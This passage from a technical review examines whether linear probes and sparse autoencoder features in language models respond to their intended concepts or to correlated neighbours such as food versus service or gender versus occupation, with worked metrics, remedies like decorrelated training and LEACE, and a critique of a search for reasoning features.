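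The third measure requires edited reviews. The researcher takes a review, changes the food from bad to good or the reverse, leaves everything else alone, and records how far the score moves. A change counts as positive if it goes towards the kind of food that accompanied good service in the probe's training data. The edit shift is the average change, divided by the gap between the average scores of the two target classes:

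$$\text{edit shift} = \frac{\text{average change in } s \text{ when only } N \text{ changes}}{\text{average } s \text{ for } T=1 \;-\; \text{average } s \text{ for } T=0}.$$

The researcher calculates this gap on reviews in which food and service are uncorrelated. Otherwise some of the gap would come from the food, and the edit shift would look too small.

An average can hide changes in opposite directions. If half the edits raise the score by 0.3 and half lower it by 0.3, the average is zero although the detector responds to every edit. Klein therefore also reports the average size of the changes, regardless of direction. He also measures the effect of changing the target, service, because a detector that always gave the same score would never respond to food but would not be measuring service.

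### Two detectors compared

Suppose again that good and bad service are equally common and that food agrees with service in 90% of reviews. One detector's score is exactly $T + 1.2N$, so it weights the food more than the service. Another's is $T + 0.6N$.

| Service | Food | Share of reviews | $T + 1.2N$ | $T + 0.6N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 45% | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Good | Bad | 5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
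| Bad | Good | 5% | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Bad | Bad | 45% | 0 | 0 |

The first detector's AUROC is the probability that it scores a random good-service review higher than a random bad-service one. It gets the order wrong only when the good-service review has bad food, scoring 1.0, and the bad-service review has good food, scoring 1.2. Each of these happens one time in ten, so both happen together one time in a hundred, and the AUROC is 0.99. The conflict measure uses only these pairs, and the detector orders all of them wrongly, so conflict is 0.

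Changing only the food moves this score by 1.2. When food and service are uncorrelated, the two service classes have average scores of 1.6 and 0.6, a gap of 1. Dividing the change in score by this gap gives an edit shift of 1.2, so changing the food has a larger effect than changing the service. If the researcher had calculated the gap on the original reviews, it would have been 1.96, and the edit shift would have appeared to be only 0.61.

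With $T + 0.6N$, every good-service review scores at least 1.0 and every bad-service review scores at most 0.6, so the AUROC and conflict are both 1. The dependence on food shows up only in the leakage and the edit shift.

| | $T$ alone | $T + 0.6N$ | $T + 1.2N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Conflict | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leakage | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edit shift | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Both detectors that use the food have the maximum leakage, even though one uses it twice as much, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In this example without noise, a score of $T + 0.01N$ would also have a leakage of 0.5, since good food would always score very slightly higher. Conflict is also crude here, because it changes from 1 to 0 as the weight on food passes 1. Noise in real scores makes both measures change more gradually, but only the edit shift directly measures how much the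 nuisance moves the score.

Leakage can also mislead in the other direction, by being above zero for a measure that ignores the food completely. "Good service" covers everything from adequate to superb, and restaurants with good food may be more likely to have superb service. A perfect measure of service quality would then give good-service reviews higher scores, on average, when the food was also good. Editing only the food in a single review avoids this problem because the service stays the same.

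Whether an edit shift of 0.6 matters depends on what the detector is for. It wouldn't matter to someone who only wants to sort reviews into good and bad service, because a threshold of 0.8 would sort them all correctly. It would matter to the restaurant chain that compares its branches. If a better cook raises the share of a branch's reviews with good food from 50% to 100%, the branch's average score rises by 0.3, the same amount as if the share with good service had risen from 50% to 80%.

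### A procedure for testing a detector

To use these measures, a researcher must first choose a nuisance and collect suitable texts. For a detector named after deception, they could do so as follows.

1. List the plausible neighbours before looking at the detector's results. Statements that the writer knows to be false belong on the list, as do fiction, reports about lies and words such as "secretly". It helps to ask someone who had no part in building the detector, since whoever chose the training texts may overlook the same things twice. A list of easy neighbours makes a detector look better than it is. Campbell and Fiske remark that social poise is probably easy to tell from an interest in art, but that it should also be told from leadership.

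2. Fill all four combinations of target and neighbour. If the neighbour is "a statement the writer knows to be false", the four are a lie, an attempt to mislead with true statements, a short story and an honest report. Attempts to mislead with true statements may be hard to find, so the researcher may have to write them. Equal numbers of each make it possible to estimate leakage and conflict, and weighting the four groups can then reproduce any natural mixture, as Klein does when he calculates AUROC. One combination may be impossible, such as a dog that isn't an animal. The groups may also differ in ways nobody intended, for example if all the stories are in the past tense.

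3. Add hard negatives for the other neighbours on the list, and report a separate result for each kind. A pooled result can hide one serious confusion among many easy cases. Positive examples without the usual cues are needed too, such as a polite, carefully worded deception. A detector can still pass for the wrong reason. If it gives low scores to novels because they contain a lot of dialogue, it may fail on a story told without any.

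4. Make minimal edits, and make placebo edits to compare them with. A minimal edit changes only the neighbour. A placebo edit changes neither the target nor the neighbour, for instance by replacing a neutral word with a synonym, and so shows how much the score moves when the wording changes at all. In Klein's experiments, the typical placebo edit moved the score by only 1% to 6% of the gap between the target classes. However, his placebo edits to restaurant reviews were smaller than the rewrites of the food, so they may underestimate the effect of wording there. Some neighbours resist editing altogether. Klein tried replacing the group mentioned in online comments to see whether a toxicity score changed, but swapping the group in a sentence about discrimination can turn it into a different claim.

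5. Have someone else check the edits. Klein used two language models as judges and didn't tell them which text was the edited one or what was supposed to have changed. On restaurant reviews that people had also labelled, the two judges together rejected 84% of the edits that had failed to change the intended aspect. Of the edits they accepted, 94% were correct according to the people's labels. They also rejected half of the correct ones, so the surviving edits may not be typical. Klein then planted errors in edits to product reviews. One judge on its own accepted most of the edits in which he had made the opinion clearly stronger or weaker, while at most 18% got past both. Two judges can still miss the same error, particularly if they learned from similar data.

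6. Search for counterexamples outside the prepared tests. The researcher can run the detector on a large collection of ordinary text and read the highest-scoring passages that contain no deception, as well as known deceptions with low scores. Another approach is to ask people or a language model to write texts that raise the score without deceiving anyone, or to insert suspected cue words, as Ma and colleagues did with "therefore". Any counterexample suggests a new neighbour, which can go back to the first step. Finding none is weaker evidence. The collection may contain few examples of the relevant kind, and people who search for counterexamples tend to try the ones they can already imagine.

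Repeated rounds of testing can't rule out a similar concept that nobody has listed. Campbell and Fiske compare this limit to the impossibility of proving that something doesn't exist. For example, a service probe that doesn't respond to the food might still respond to the price of the meal, and edits to the food wouldn't reveal this. An accurate report of a good result therefore names the similar concepts that were tested, as in "this probe separates service from food".

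## Why do accurate probes pick up neighbouring concepts, and can this be prevented?

Probes respond to neighbouring concepts for two main reasons. The target and the neighbour may occur together so often in the training texts that using both makes the probe more accurate. The network may also store the two concepts along similar directions, so that even a probe trained on balanced texts responds to both. Researchers can reduce the problem considerably, often with little loss of accuracy, but most methods require them to know which neighbour to look for and to label it.

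### Training data in which the concepts go together

If the activations give only a noisy signal of a review's opinion of the service, and that opinion matches its opinion of the food in nine out of ten training reviews, a probe for service would make fewer mistakes by also using the opinion of the food.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe for the service may also use the food, even when the activations indicate the service perfectly. A linear probe draws a boundary through the space of activations, and many boundaries may sort the training texts correctly. Under common training methods, the probe tends towards the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance to the nearest training example. Using the food can increase this margin even when it can't improve the accuracy.

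For example, suppose the activations consist of one number for service and one for food. In mild reviews, both are +1 or both are −1. In blunt reviews, service is +3 and food is −1, or service is −3 and food is +1. A probe that uses only the service number classifies all of these reviews correctly, and the nearest ones are at a distance of 1 from its boundary. A probe that weights the two numbers equally also classifies them all correctly, but the nearest ones are at a distance of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours the second probe, which will wrongly classify the service as bad in a new review with service at +1 and food at −2.

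The proof by Kumar and colleagues only requires the neighbouring concept to predict the label among the examples closest to the boundary of a probe that ignores that concept. Here, those examples are the mild reviews. The proof also assumes that the network keeps the two concepts entirely separate, so the probe picks up the neighbour because of the training examples, not the network.

An image probe can often identify a concept even when its positive training examples show only neighbouring concepts. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on ResNet50, a network that classifies photographs. For horses, they first trained a standard probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then collected 50 horse-free images that this probe had misclassified as horses, and trained a second probe to distinguish them from ordinary horse-free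 images, so none of its training examples contained a horse. Across all 148 objects, probes trained in this second way classified 74% of new images correctly, compared with 81% for standard probes and 50% for guessing.

The directions of the two kinds of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of only 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the standard probes' accuracy comes from things that accompany the object. The 0.62 average probably overstates how similar the directions are, because they chose the second probe's examples for having high scores on the first, which would make the two directions similar anyway.

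Their other test doesn't have this weakness. They kept the objects in the test images but replaced the backgrounds with random ones, and the accuracy of standard probes fell from 83% to 55%. The unnatural look of the composite images may explain some of this drop, but the accuracy of probes trained to locate the object within the image fell only from 63% to 59%, so the standard probes depended more on the background. The probe for cars, for instance, seemed to respond to roads and vegetation.

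With text, even the wording of the training examples can determine what a probe responds to. Some researchers look for a direction that indicates whether a model recognises it is being evaluated. They do this by comparing prompts that announce an evaluation with prompts that don't. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) varied only the wording of the announcement. This changed the probe's score and whether the score rose or fell with model size. Two published studies had disagreed about that trend, and Noël reproduced both results by choosing different prompts.

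### Equally accurate probes compared

Klein measured how much this matters among probes that are equally good at predicting the target. His two language models were Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with about 7 and 9 billion parameters. For each text, he averaged the activations over all tokens at one of seven layers, then trained three kinds of linear probe:

- a difference of means, which takes the average activations of texts with the target and subtracts the average of those without it;
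- logistic regression, which adjusts the weights to predict the labels, with five settings for how strongly it discourages large weights;
- partial least squares, which builds the score from a few directions in the activations that vary with the label.

The various settings produced 70 probes for each target and neighbour. Each probe was trained on three samples of up to 2,000 texts, in which the target and the neighbour agreed 90% of the time.

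Besides restaurant reviews, Klein used biographies of surgeons and nurses, with the person's gender as the neighbour, and positive and negative product reviews from Amazon. For the product reviews, he separately studied two neighbours, negation (words such as "not" and "never") and first-person wording (such as "I" and "my"). A language model edited the biographies and product reviews, for example by replacing "doesn't work" with "fails". Klein kept only the edits that both of his judges accepted.

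The table gives the edit shifts of probes that were statistically tied for the best AUROC. An edit shift of 1 means changing only the neighbouring concept moves the probe's score as much as changing the target concept.

| Target | Neighbour | Best AUROC (Qwen, Gemma) | Edit shift, Qwen | Edit shift, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service | Food | 0.966, 0.979 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.998, 0.998 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
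| Negative product review | First person | 0.993, 0.994 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |
| Negative product review | Negation | 0.992, 0.994 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |

In the biographies, 65 of the 70 Qwen probes tied for the best AUROC, so choosing among them by accuracy would be arbitrary. But changing the person's gender shifted the outputs of some of these probes more than four times as much as those of others.

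Small differences in accuracy also didn't reliably indicate which probes were less sensitive to the neighbouring concept. Klein calculated the rank correlation between AUROC and edit shift, which would be −1 if the more accurate probes were always less sensitive to the neighbour and +1 if always more sensitive. It ranged from −0.61 for Gemma on restaurant reviews to +0.38 for Gemma on biographies. These values are rough, since many of the probes are variants of one another, but they give no general reason to trust the most accurate probe. Checking that a probe responds to its target doesn't identify the less sensitive probes either, since all the restaurant probes with a nearly maximal AUROC passed that check.

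### First person and negation

The product reviews help show where the sensitivity comes from. Negation is naturally associated with complaints, appearing in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones. First-person wording is about equally common in both, at 66% and 68%. If probes picked up neighbouring concepts because they naturally occur with the target, the negation edits should have moved the scores more than the first-person edits did.

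Klein built training samples in which each neighbouring concept agreed with the label 90% of the time. The median edit shift was 0.12 to 0.17 for first person and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. He concludes that a probe's sensitivity to a neighbour depends on its training data, not on how the words are used in ordinary reviews.

The comparison exaggerates the difference between the two neighbours. Replacing "not good" with "bad" makes a complaint sound stronger, which pushes the score in the opposite direction from the training correlation and partly hides its effect. It is fairer to compare how much the edit shift rises when the training sample goes from no correlation to 90% agreement. It rose by 0.11 to 0.16 for first person and by 0.09 to 0.11 for negation. So the probes picked up the two neighbours to a more similar degree, but they still picked up first person at least as much as negation,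 even though first person has no natural connection with complaints. Two neighbours are too few to show that natural association never matters.

### Concepts with overlapping directions

Balanced training data does not always solve the problem, because the directions for the two concepts may overlap. Suppose the activations for a review are

$$x = T u + N v + \text{noise},$$

where $T$ is 1 for good service, $N$ is 1 for good food, and $u$ and $v$ are directions of length 1 with cosine similarity $c$. Good and bad reviews are equally common for both, and $r$ is the correlation between food and service in the training sample. A difference-of-means probe then has the direction $u + r v$. Changing the food moves its score by $c + r$, and changing the service moves it by $1 + rc$, so

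$$\text{edit shift} = \frac{c + r}{1 + rc}.$$

If the directions are at right angles and food agrees with service in 90% of the training reviews, then $c = 0$, $r = 0.8$ and the edit shift is 0.8. If the training reviews are balanced, then $r = 0$ and the edit shift equals $c$, so a cosine similarity of 0.7 still gives an edit shift of 0.7.

Klein simulated activations of this form. With balanced training, increasing the overlap raised the edit shift of the standard probes by 0.83 to 0.87 but changed their AUROC by at most 0.03, so overlap is hard to detect from a probe's accuracy.

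Concept directions may overlap because networks seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, illustrates this with five directions in a plane, which cannot all be at right angles to each other. It also cautions that a neuron responding to two concepts doesn't prove that their directions overlap. Rotating two perpendicular directions can make every neuron respond to both concepts while keeping the concepts perfectly separable.

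In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and rebuild lists of the words that occur in internet texts. The networks gave similar directions to words that often occurred together, so that each word's presence strengthened the signal for the others, although a network with thousands of dimensions could in principle give overlapping directions to concepts that rarely occur together instead. If language models behave like these small networks, the concepts that researchers most need to tell apart will tend to have similar directions.

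But similar probe directions aren't always evidence of this. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) found that probes for beards and neckties, which often appear together in photographs of men, had similar directions. Correlated training images can produce this similarity even if the network's own directions for the two concepts are at right angles. In the formula above, the service probe's direction would be $u + rv$ and the food probe's $v + ru$. If $c = 0$ and $r = 0.8$, their cosine similarity would be 0.98.

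To avoid this, Klein estimated the food direction from reviews with the same service label. That direction still had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83 with the service direction, perhaps because praise for the food and praise for the service share a general element of praise. The overlap also predicted the edit shifts of difference-of-means probes trained on balanced reviews, with an average error of 0.11.

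Overlap makes it harder, but not impossible, for a probe to tell two concepts apart. A service probe can ignore food by using only the part of the service direction at right angles to the food direction. This part has length $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, which is 0.76 when the cosine $c$ between the directions is 0.65, and 0.56 when it is 0.83. The shorter length means a weaker signal, so the same noise causes more errors. Logistic regression can find such a compromise by itself because its training accounts for noise. On balanced restaurant reviews, the logistic probes with the best development accuracy in one sample had edit shifts of only 0.13 for Qwen and 0.00 for Gemma.

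### Training on decorrelated data

The most direct remedy is to train the probe on texts in which the neighbouring concept does not help predict the label. When Klein did this, the edit shifts of the most accurate probes on biographies and product reviews fell to between −0.08 and 0.08. On restaurant reviews, they fell to between 0.02 and 0.28 for Qwen and between −0.10 and 0.08 for Gemma.

These are averages, and the scores of individual restaurant reviews still changed. For a typical Qwen probe, changing what a review said about the food moved its score by 25% of the gap between good and bad service. Some scores rose and others fell, so the net shift was 7% of that gap. Some of this movement may come from rewording the sentence rather than from the food.

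The best AUROC for Qwen on restaurant reviews also fell, from 0.966 to 0.924. At least part of the decline comes from the change in test reviews, because Klein tested each group of probes on the same mixture of reviews he had trained them on. When food and service usually agree, a probe can get a higher AUROC by using the food, but this doesn't help in a balanced test.

Decorrelating a dataset can also mean discarding most of it. In 2,000 reviews where food and service agree 90% of the time, only 200 have one good and the other bad. If those 200 split evenly, the largest set with equal numbers of all four combinations has 400 reviews. If a combination never occurs, as in SAEBench's set of only male professors and female nurses, researchers have to find or write new examples.

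*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) trained a probe on a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. The probe estimated how much of the task the robot had completed, and it accounted for 95% of the variation in progress. But its estimate hardly changed when the researchers replaced "put the pear onto the plate" with "put the apple onto the plate" and kept the same images, so it had probably relied on the images alone. They then added examples with mismatched instructions, labelled as showing no progress, which is only an approximation. The retrained probe responded to the instruction, but the new examples may not account for the whole improvement because the researchers also moved the probe to a later layer.

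### Removing the neighbour from the activations

Another approach is to find the neighbour's direction and subtract it from the activations before training the probe. That direction is difficult to isolate because a probe for the neighbour can be confounded too. A gender probe trained on biographies may partly use occupation, so removing the probe's direction also removes information about occupation.

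Kumar and colleagues tested iterative null-space projection, a method that repeatedly trains a probe for the unwanted concept and removes the direction the probe finds. They started with classifiers that didn't use the unwanted concept, so removing it should have changed nothing. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicted another, and the unwanted concept was the presence of words such as "no" and "never". Whenever these words were correlated with contradiction in the data, repeated removal reduced the classifier to random guessing. Stopping early could also do damage, because partial removal can mix the two concepts. In a synthetic dataset, this made a classifier that had ignored sentence length become sensitive to it partway through the process.

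*LEACE* (2023) replaced this repetition with a single formula. It changes the activations as little as possible while making them uncorrelated with the unwanted concept. On the data used for fitting, no linear probe can then predict the concept better than a constant guess.

However, this can be the wrong requirement when the target and the neighbour are correlated. Suppose food and service agree in 90% of reviews. A perfect service score $T$, which is 1 for good service and 0 for bad, averages 0.9 among reviews with good food and 0.1 among those with bad food, although it ignores the food. LEACE makes the two averages equal. The score $T - 0.8N$, where $N$ is 1 for good food and 0 for bad, meets this requirement and still responds to service. It averages 0.1 in both groups, but for the same service it is 0.8 lower when the food is good. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove the general result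 in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. If two yes-or-no properties are correlated, removing all linear information about one must either destroy the linear signal for the other or leave information about the first among examples with the same value of the second.

Their solution is to compare only examples with the same target label. They studied hospital X-rays, where the target was a collapsed lung and the unwanted property was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. After LEACE, tubes could still be detected among images with the same diagnosis. Removing only the differences within each diagnosis restored most of the accuracy that linear probes had lost with LEACE, and left a similar amount of information about the tubes.

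Klein used the same idea. He subtracted the average differences between reviews that described good and bad food but the same service, then trained logistic probes on what remained. With Qwen and correlated training data, this reduced the edit shift from 0.22 to 0.07 on biographies, from 0.17 to 0.07 for first person, and from 0.83 to 0.34 on restaurant reviews. The AUROC was statistically equivalent to that of an ordinary probe for biographies and first person, but the comparison on restaurant reviews was too imprecise to establish equivalence.

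Erogullari and colleagues instead train probes for many concepts together, with a penalty that pushes their directions towards right angles. Their probes became almost perpendicular and largely kept their AUROC, but that doesn't establish that each one responds only to its own concept. Suppose the true directions for service and food, $u$ and $v$, are at right angles, and the probes learn $u + 0.5v$ for service and $v - 0.5u$ for food. These are also at right angles, and without noise both probes have an AUROC of 1, but changing the food moves the service score half as far as changing the service does.

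### Choosing a better probe

Since equally accurate probes differ so much, researchers can also get a better probe by choosing among those they already have. Klein set aside some labelled texts and selected the probe with the best conflict result, which is the AUROC on texts where the labels for the target and the neighbour differ. This requires labels for the neighbour but no edited texts. The table gives the selected probe's average edit shift, for Qwen and then Gemma, after training with 90% agreement.

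| Target and neighbour | Chosen by AUROC | Chosen by conflict | Chosen by conflict, with erased probes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 0.69, 0.41 | 0.54, 0.26 | 0.34, 0.11 |
| Occupation and gender | 0.22, 0.24 | 0.13, 0.14 | 0.03, 0.02 |
| Sentiment and first person | 0.17, 0.10 | 0.11, 0.08 | 0.07, 0.04 |
| Sentiment and negation | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.00 |

Choosing among the standard probes reduced the average AUROC by at most 0.012. When the options included probes trained after removing the neighbouring concept, choosing by conflict always led to one of those, and the average AUROC fell by at most 0.007. Choosing by low leakage was less reliable and made the negation result slightly worse.

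Choosing by conflict lowered the AUROC more for toxicity in online comments, where the neighbouring concept was a mention of Muslims or LGBTQ people. Klein treats this as a supplementary case because his judges rejected most of the edits. The most accurate probes tended to score harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither. In one variant, which read only the last token, choosing by conflict cut the edit shift from 0.67 to 0.09 but lowered the AUROC by 0.156.

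Some of that loss is unavoidable, because if mentions of a group predict the toxicity label in a sample, a probe that ignores them gives up predictive information. The loss is worth accepting for anyone who wants to describe the score as a measure of toxicity.

### What the remedies leave untested

All of Klein's remedies address one named neighbour at a time. Balancing several neighbours at once requires examples of every combination, and five yes-or-no neighbours plus a target already give 64. Methods that don't name a neighbour can help somewhat. For example, the image probes trained to locate their objects were less affected by background changes, but were also much less accurate on ordinary images.

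The edits are imperfect too. Klein's judges accepted only 41% of the food edits, leaving 86 pairs of reviews. Using all the edits would have raised the highest edit shift among the nearly best Qwen probes from 0.89 to 1.15, but would have barely changed the ranking of the probes. Two other language models judged 12% to 22% of a sample of the accepted negation edits to be wrong, usually because the edit changed the strength of the opinion. Klein also tested only linear probes on two fairly small models, so his results don't show whether nonlinear probes or SAE features have the same problem.

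## Do sparse autoencoder features separate concepts better than probes?

An SAE learns its features without labels, so an analyst's badly chosen set of labelled reviews can't distort them. This raised the hope that SAE features would follow the network's own distinctions between concepts, whereas a probe follows whatever predicts its labels. So far, little evidence supports this hope. Many SAE features respond to wording or miss clear examples of the concept they are named after. In one direct comparison on photographs of birds, SAE features matched people's labels less well than probes did.

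SAEs are trained without labels, but they can still merge concepts that often occur together in the training text. Suppose a network represents good service and good food by two directions at right angles, each of length 1. If an SAE has one feature for each, a review that praises both activates each feature at a strength of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature whose direction lies halfway between them can reconstruct the same activations at a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Training penalises the total strength, so if the SAE has a spare feature, using it for this combination lowers the penalty. The "good service" feature would then be active only in reviews that praise the service and not the food. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists this merging among the known failures of SAEs.

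### Early checks on easy concepts

In the first large studies of SAEs on language models, researchers checked whether some features matched their names. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) examined a feature for Arabic script in a very small language model. They measured how often the text was in Arabic script when the feature was active. The match was close when the activation was strong and much looser when it was weak. A year later, Templeton and colleagues found the same pattern for a Golden Gate Bridge feature.

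Both teams chose concepts that are easy to recognise and tested them mostly on ordinary text, which contains few hard negatives. For example, Persian and Urdu also use the Arabic script, but if nearly all the text in that script is Arabic, a feature for the language and a feature for the script will get almost the same result. The ratings for the Golden Gate Bridge feature used only texts on which it was active, so they could reveal false alarms but not misses.

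### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, an SAE uses several features to represent what people treat as one concept. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a bird's striped belly, which an SAE may represent with one feature for stripes and another for bellies. A researcher who named the stripes feature "striped belly" would get false alarms from striped wings. Splitting a concept into subtypes causes misses instead. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found features in a language model that each respond to one day of the week. If a researcher saw one of these features respond to a few mentions of Tuesday and named it "days of the week", it would miss most of the other days.

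Feature absorption also causes misses. For example, the broad "starts with S" feature may not activate on "short" because a narrower feature for that word does instead. Adding such narrow features to the broad one would replace many of its misses with false alarms. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. In one SAE, the feature closest to "starts with S" missed 682 tokens that start with S. Another feature covered 306 of them, but it responded to the letters "st" and was also active on "estanding". Across the SAEs, about half the tokens that activated these narrower features didn't start with the letter in question.

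### A search for reasoning features

The most thorough test of whether SAE features separate a concept from its surface cues concerns reasoning. Ma and colleagues set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature:

- It is reliably active on text that contains reasoning, and much less active on other text.
- It does not respond to other text merely because that text contains phrases such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
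- It stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in a different vocabulary or style without changing the logic.

They looked for candidates in SAEs for several language models, mainly two from Google's Gemma 3 family and a version of Meta's Llama trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They took 1,000 passages of written-out reasoning and 1,000 passages of general web text, each cut to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage. They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two average activations divided by their typical spread:

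$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{other}}}{s}.$$

By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, the candidates were the 100 features with the highest $d$. Their average $d$ in the main experiments was between 0.68 and 1.04, so they met the first criterion at least roughly.

To test the second criterion, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that most strongly activated each candidate and inserted a few of them into web text. They tried eight insertion methods, such as putting three tokens at the start of the passage or replacing three random words, and kept the largest effect. A candidate counted as responding if its activation rose by a $d$ of at least 0.2. In the 14 main combinations, 45% to 90% of the candidates responded. Across three further models, the lowest share was 43%.

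Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of the candidates that did not respond from each combination and tested them with texts written by Gemini 3 Pro, another language model from Google. Gemini received passages that activated the feature and proposed an explanation of what the feature detected. It then wrote texts that fitted the explanation but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of the original reasoning that did not fit the explanation. A text without reasoning counted as a false alarm if it activated the feature at more than half the feature's highest level on the original reasoning. A paraphrase counted as a miss if the activation was below 5% of that highest level. The search ended after three false alarms and three misses, or after ten rounds.

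One feature was active on a passage that works out how many stickers Jane has left after giving away 4 of 7. Gemini generated the hypothesis that the feature detected a first-person style with words such as "first", "next" and "effectively". A text in that style about stocking an office break room with coffee activated the feature strongly. A paraphrase of the sticker passage, beginning "Solving the sticker problem requires basic arithmetic", did not activate it.

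None of the 248 features tested in the main experiments passed this test, and neither did any of the 117 from the three further models. Many responded to phrases that announce a plan, such as "Let's break down", or to the formal tone of a textbook.

### Why a sparsity penalty favours a stable cue

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why SAEs might pick up cues in place of reasoning. The word "wait" looks much the same in every text that contains it, whereas the reasoning around it differs in subject, phrasing and order of steps. The explanation represents the activations during reasoning as

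$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g,$$

where $v_1$ is a fixed direction for the cue, $a$ is the cue's strength, and $b$ is the overall strength of the varied content. The content $g$ is random and spreads evenly over $m$ other directions, all at right angles to one another and to the cue. On average its squared length is 1, so each direction gets only a share of about $1/m$.

The SAE has one feature for each direction, so it could rebuild the activations perfectly. But training also charges a penalty of $\lambda$ times the total activity, and under this penalty the best choice is to shrink every activity by $\lambda/2$ and to set any activity smaller than that to zero. A cue stronger than $\lambda/2$ therefore survives, with strength $a - \lambda/2$. The content has a typical strength of only $b/\sqrt{m}$ in each direction, so if it spreads over enough directions, nearly all of it falls below the cutoff.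 The theorem puts a limit on the average squared length of what survives:

$$\text{surviving content} \;\le\; b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}.$$

For example, suppose the cue and the content are equally strong ($a = b = 1$) and $\lambda = 0.5$, so the cutoff is 0.25. The cue keeps a strength of 0.75, or 56% of its squared length. If the content spreads over 100 directions, its typical strength in each is 0.1, and by the formula at most 1.4% of its squared length survives. If it spreads over only 4 directions, about 42% survives. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest activities and set the rest to zero.

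The theorem depends heavily on how it describes reasoning. In the formula for $h$, examples of reasoning share only the cue, because their content averages out to zero in every direction. If the network also had a fixed direction that was active whenever it reasoned, whatever the subject, the SAE could keep that direction as easily as it keeps the cue. So the theorem explains why SAEs would fail to find a reasoning feature if the network has no single direction for reasoning, but it gives no reason to think that the network lacks one. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as a simplified model that motivates their experiments.

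### How much the reasoning study shows

The range of 45% to 90% includes small effects. Of the 1,400 candidates in the main experiments, 44% showed a large effect, 12% a medium one and 18% a small one. A feature that responds slightly to "therefore" might still respond mainly to reasoning, so it helps to compare the effect of the inserted tokens with that of real reasoning. In one layer of the smaller Gemma 3 model, the inserted tokens had an average $d$ of 1.47, larger than the 0.89 difference between reasoning and web text that had qualified these features as candidates. In two older Gemma 2 models, the inserted tokens had less than half the effect of real reasoning, and at most 8% of the candidates showed a large effect. The extent to which wording explains the candidates therefore varies greatly between models.

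Keeping the best of eight results doesn't inflate these numbers much. With 500 passages in each group, random variation in $d$ is about 0.06, so even the best of eight would rarely reach 0.2 by chance. A more serious problem is that Ma and colleagues compared the altered passages with unaltered ones. Three stray words at the start of a web page are odd, and some features may respond to that. Inserting three random words as a control would have measured this effect.

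The last test by Ma and colleagues is strict because it searches for failures instead of estimating how common they are. Gemini wrote five texts of each type per round, and a feature could fail because of 3 false alarms and 3 misses among 50 attempts at each. But 75% of the 153 features for which they report the number of rounds failed within two, so at least three in ten texts of each type caused the intended error. Failures this easy to produce matter to anyone who wants to use the feature as a detector.

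Not every counterexample is clearly valid. One of the texts "without reasoning" explains how to pack china, including wrapping the plates separately to keep them safe. Choosing a means to an end is reasoning on many definitions. Some paraphrases also change more than the wording. The original passage about stickers shows someone working out that the problem calls for subtraction, while the paraphrase only states this. A feature for working out what to do next should therefore be less active on the paraphrase. But this doesn't explain why the same feature was active on the report about coffee. Gemini proposed the explanations, wrote the texts and gave the final verdicts, so an independent judge would have been useful.

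The procedure has no positive control, such as a feature known to be sound, that should pass. Because every feature failed, the results can't show whether a sound one would have passed. One could create a control by asking people, or a separate language model, to rate how much reasoning each text contains, and then searching for texts that fool them. If the raters failed as often as the SAE features did, the criteria would be too strict or the concept too vague. A feature for Arabic script wouldn't work as a control, because inserting Arabic words should activate it.

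The way Ma and colleagues chose candidate features also limits the conclusion. One of their two reasoning datasets contains solutions to hard maths problems, which differ from web pages in subject and tone as well as in reasoning. The other covers general questions. Depending on the layer, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for one dataset were also in the top 100 for the other. Features that represent reasoning in general should have appeared in both lists, so the method was probably selecting features for the style of each dataset. A real reasoning feature could have ranked too low to be tested. It might also need more than 64 tokens of text to detect an argument.

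The study therefore gives good reason to distrust features labeled "reasoning" on the basis of a contrast like this one, but it doesn't show that SAEs contain no reasoning feature. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that information about reasoning may be spread over many features, or that single features may mix cues with some aspect of reasoning.

### Features that miss similar texts

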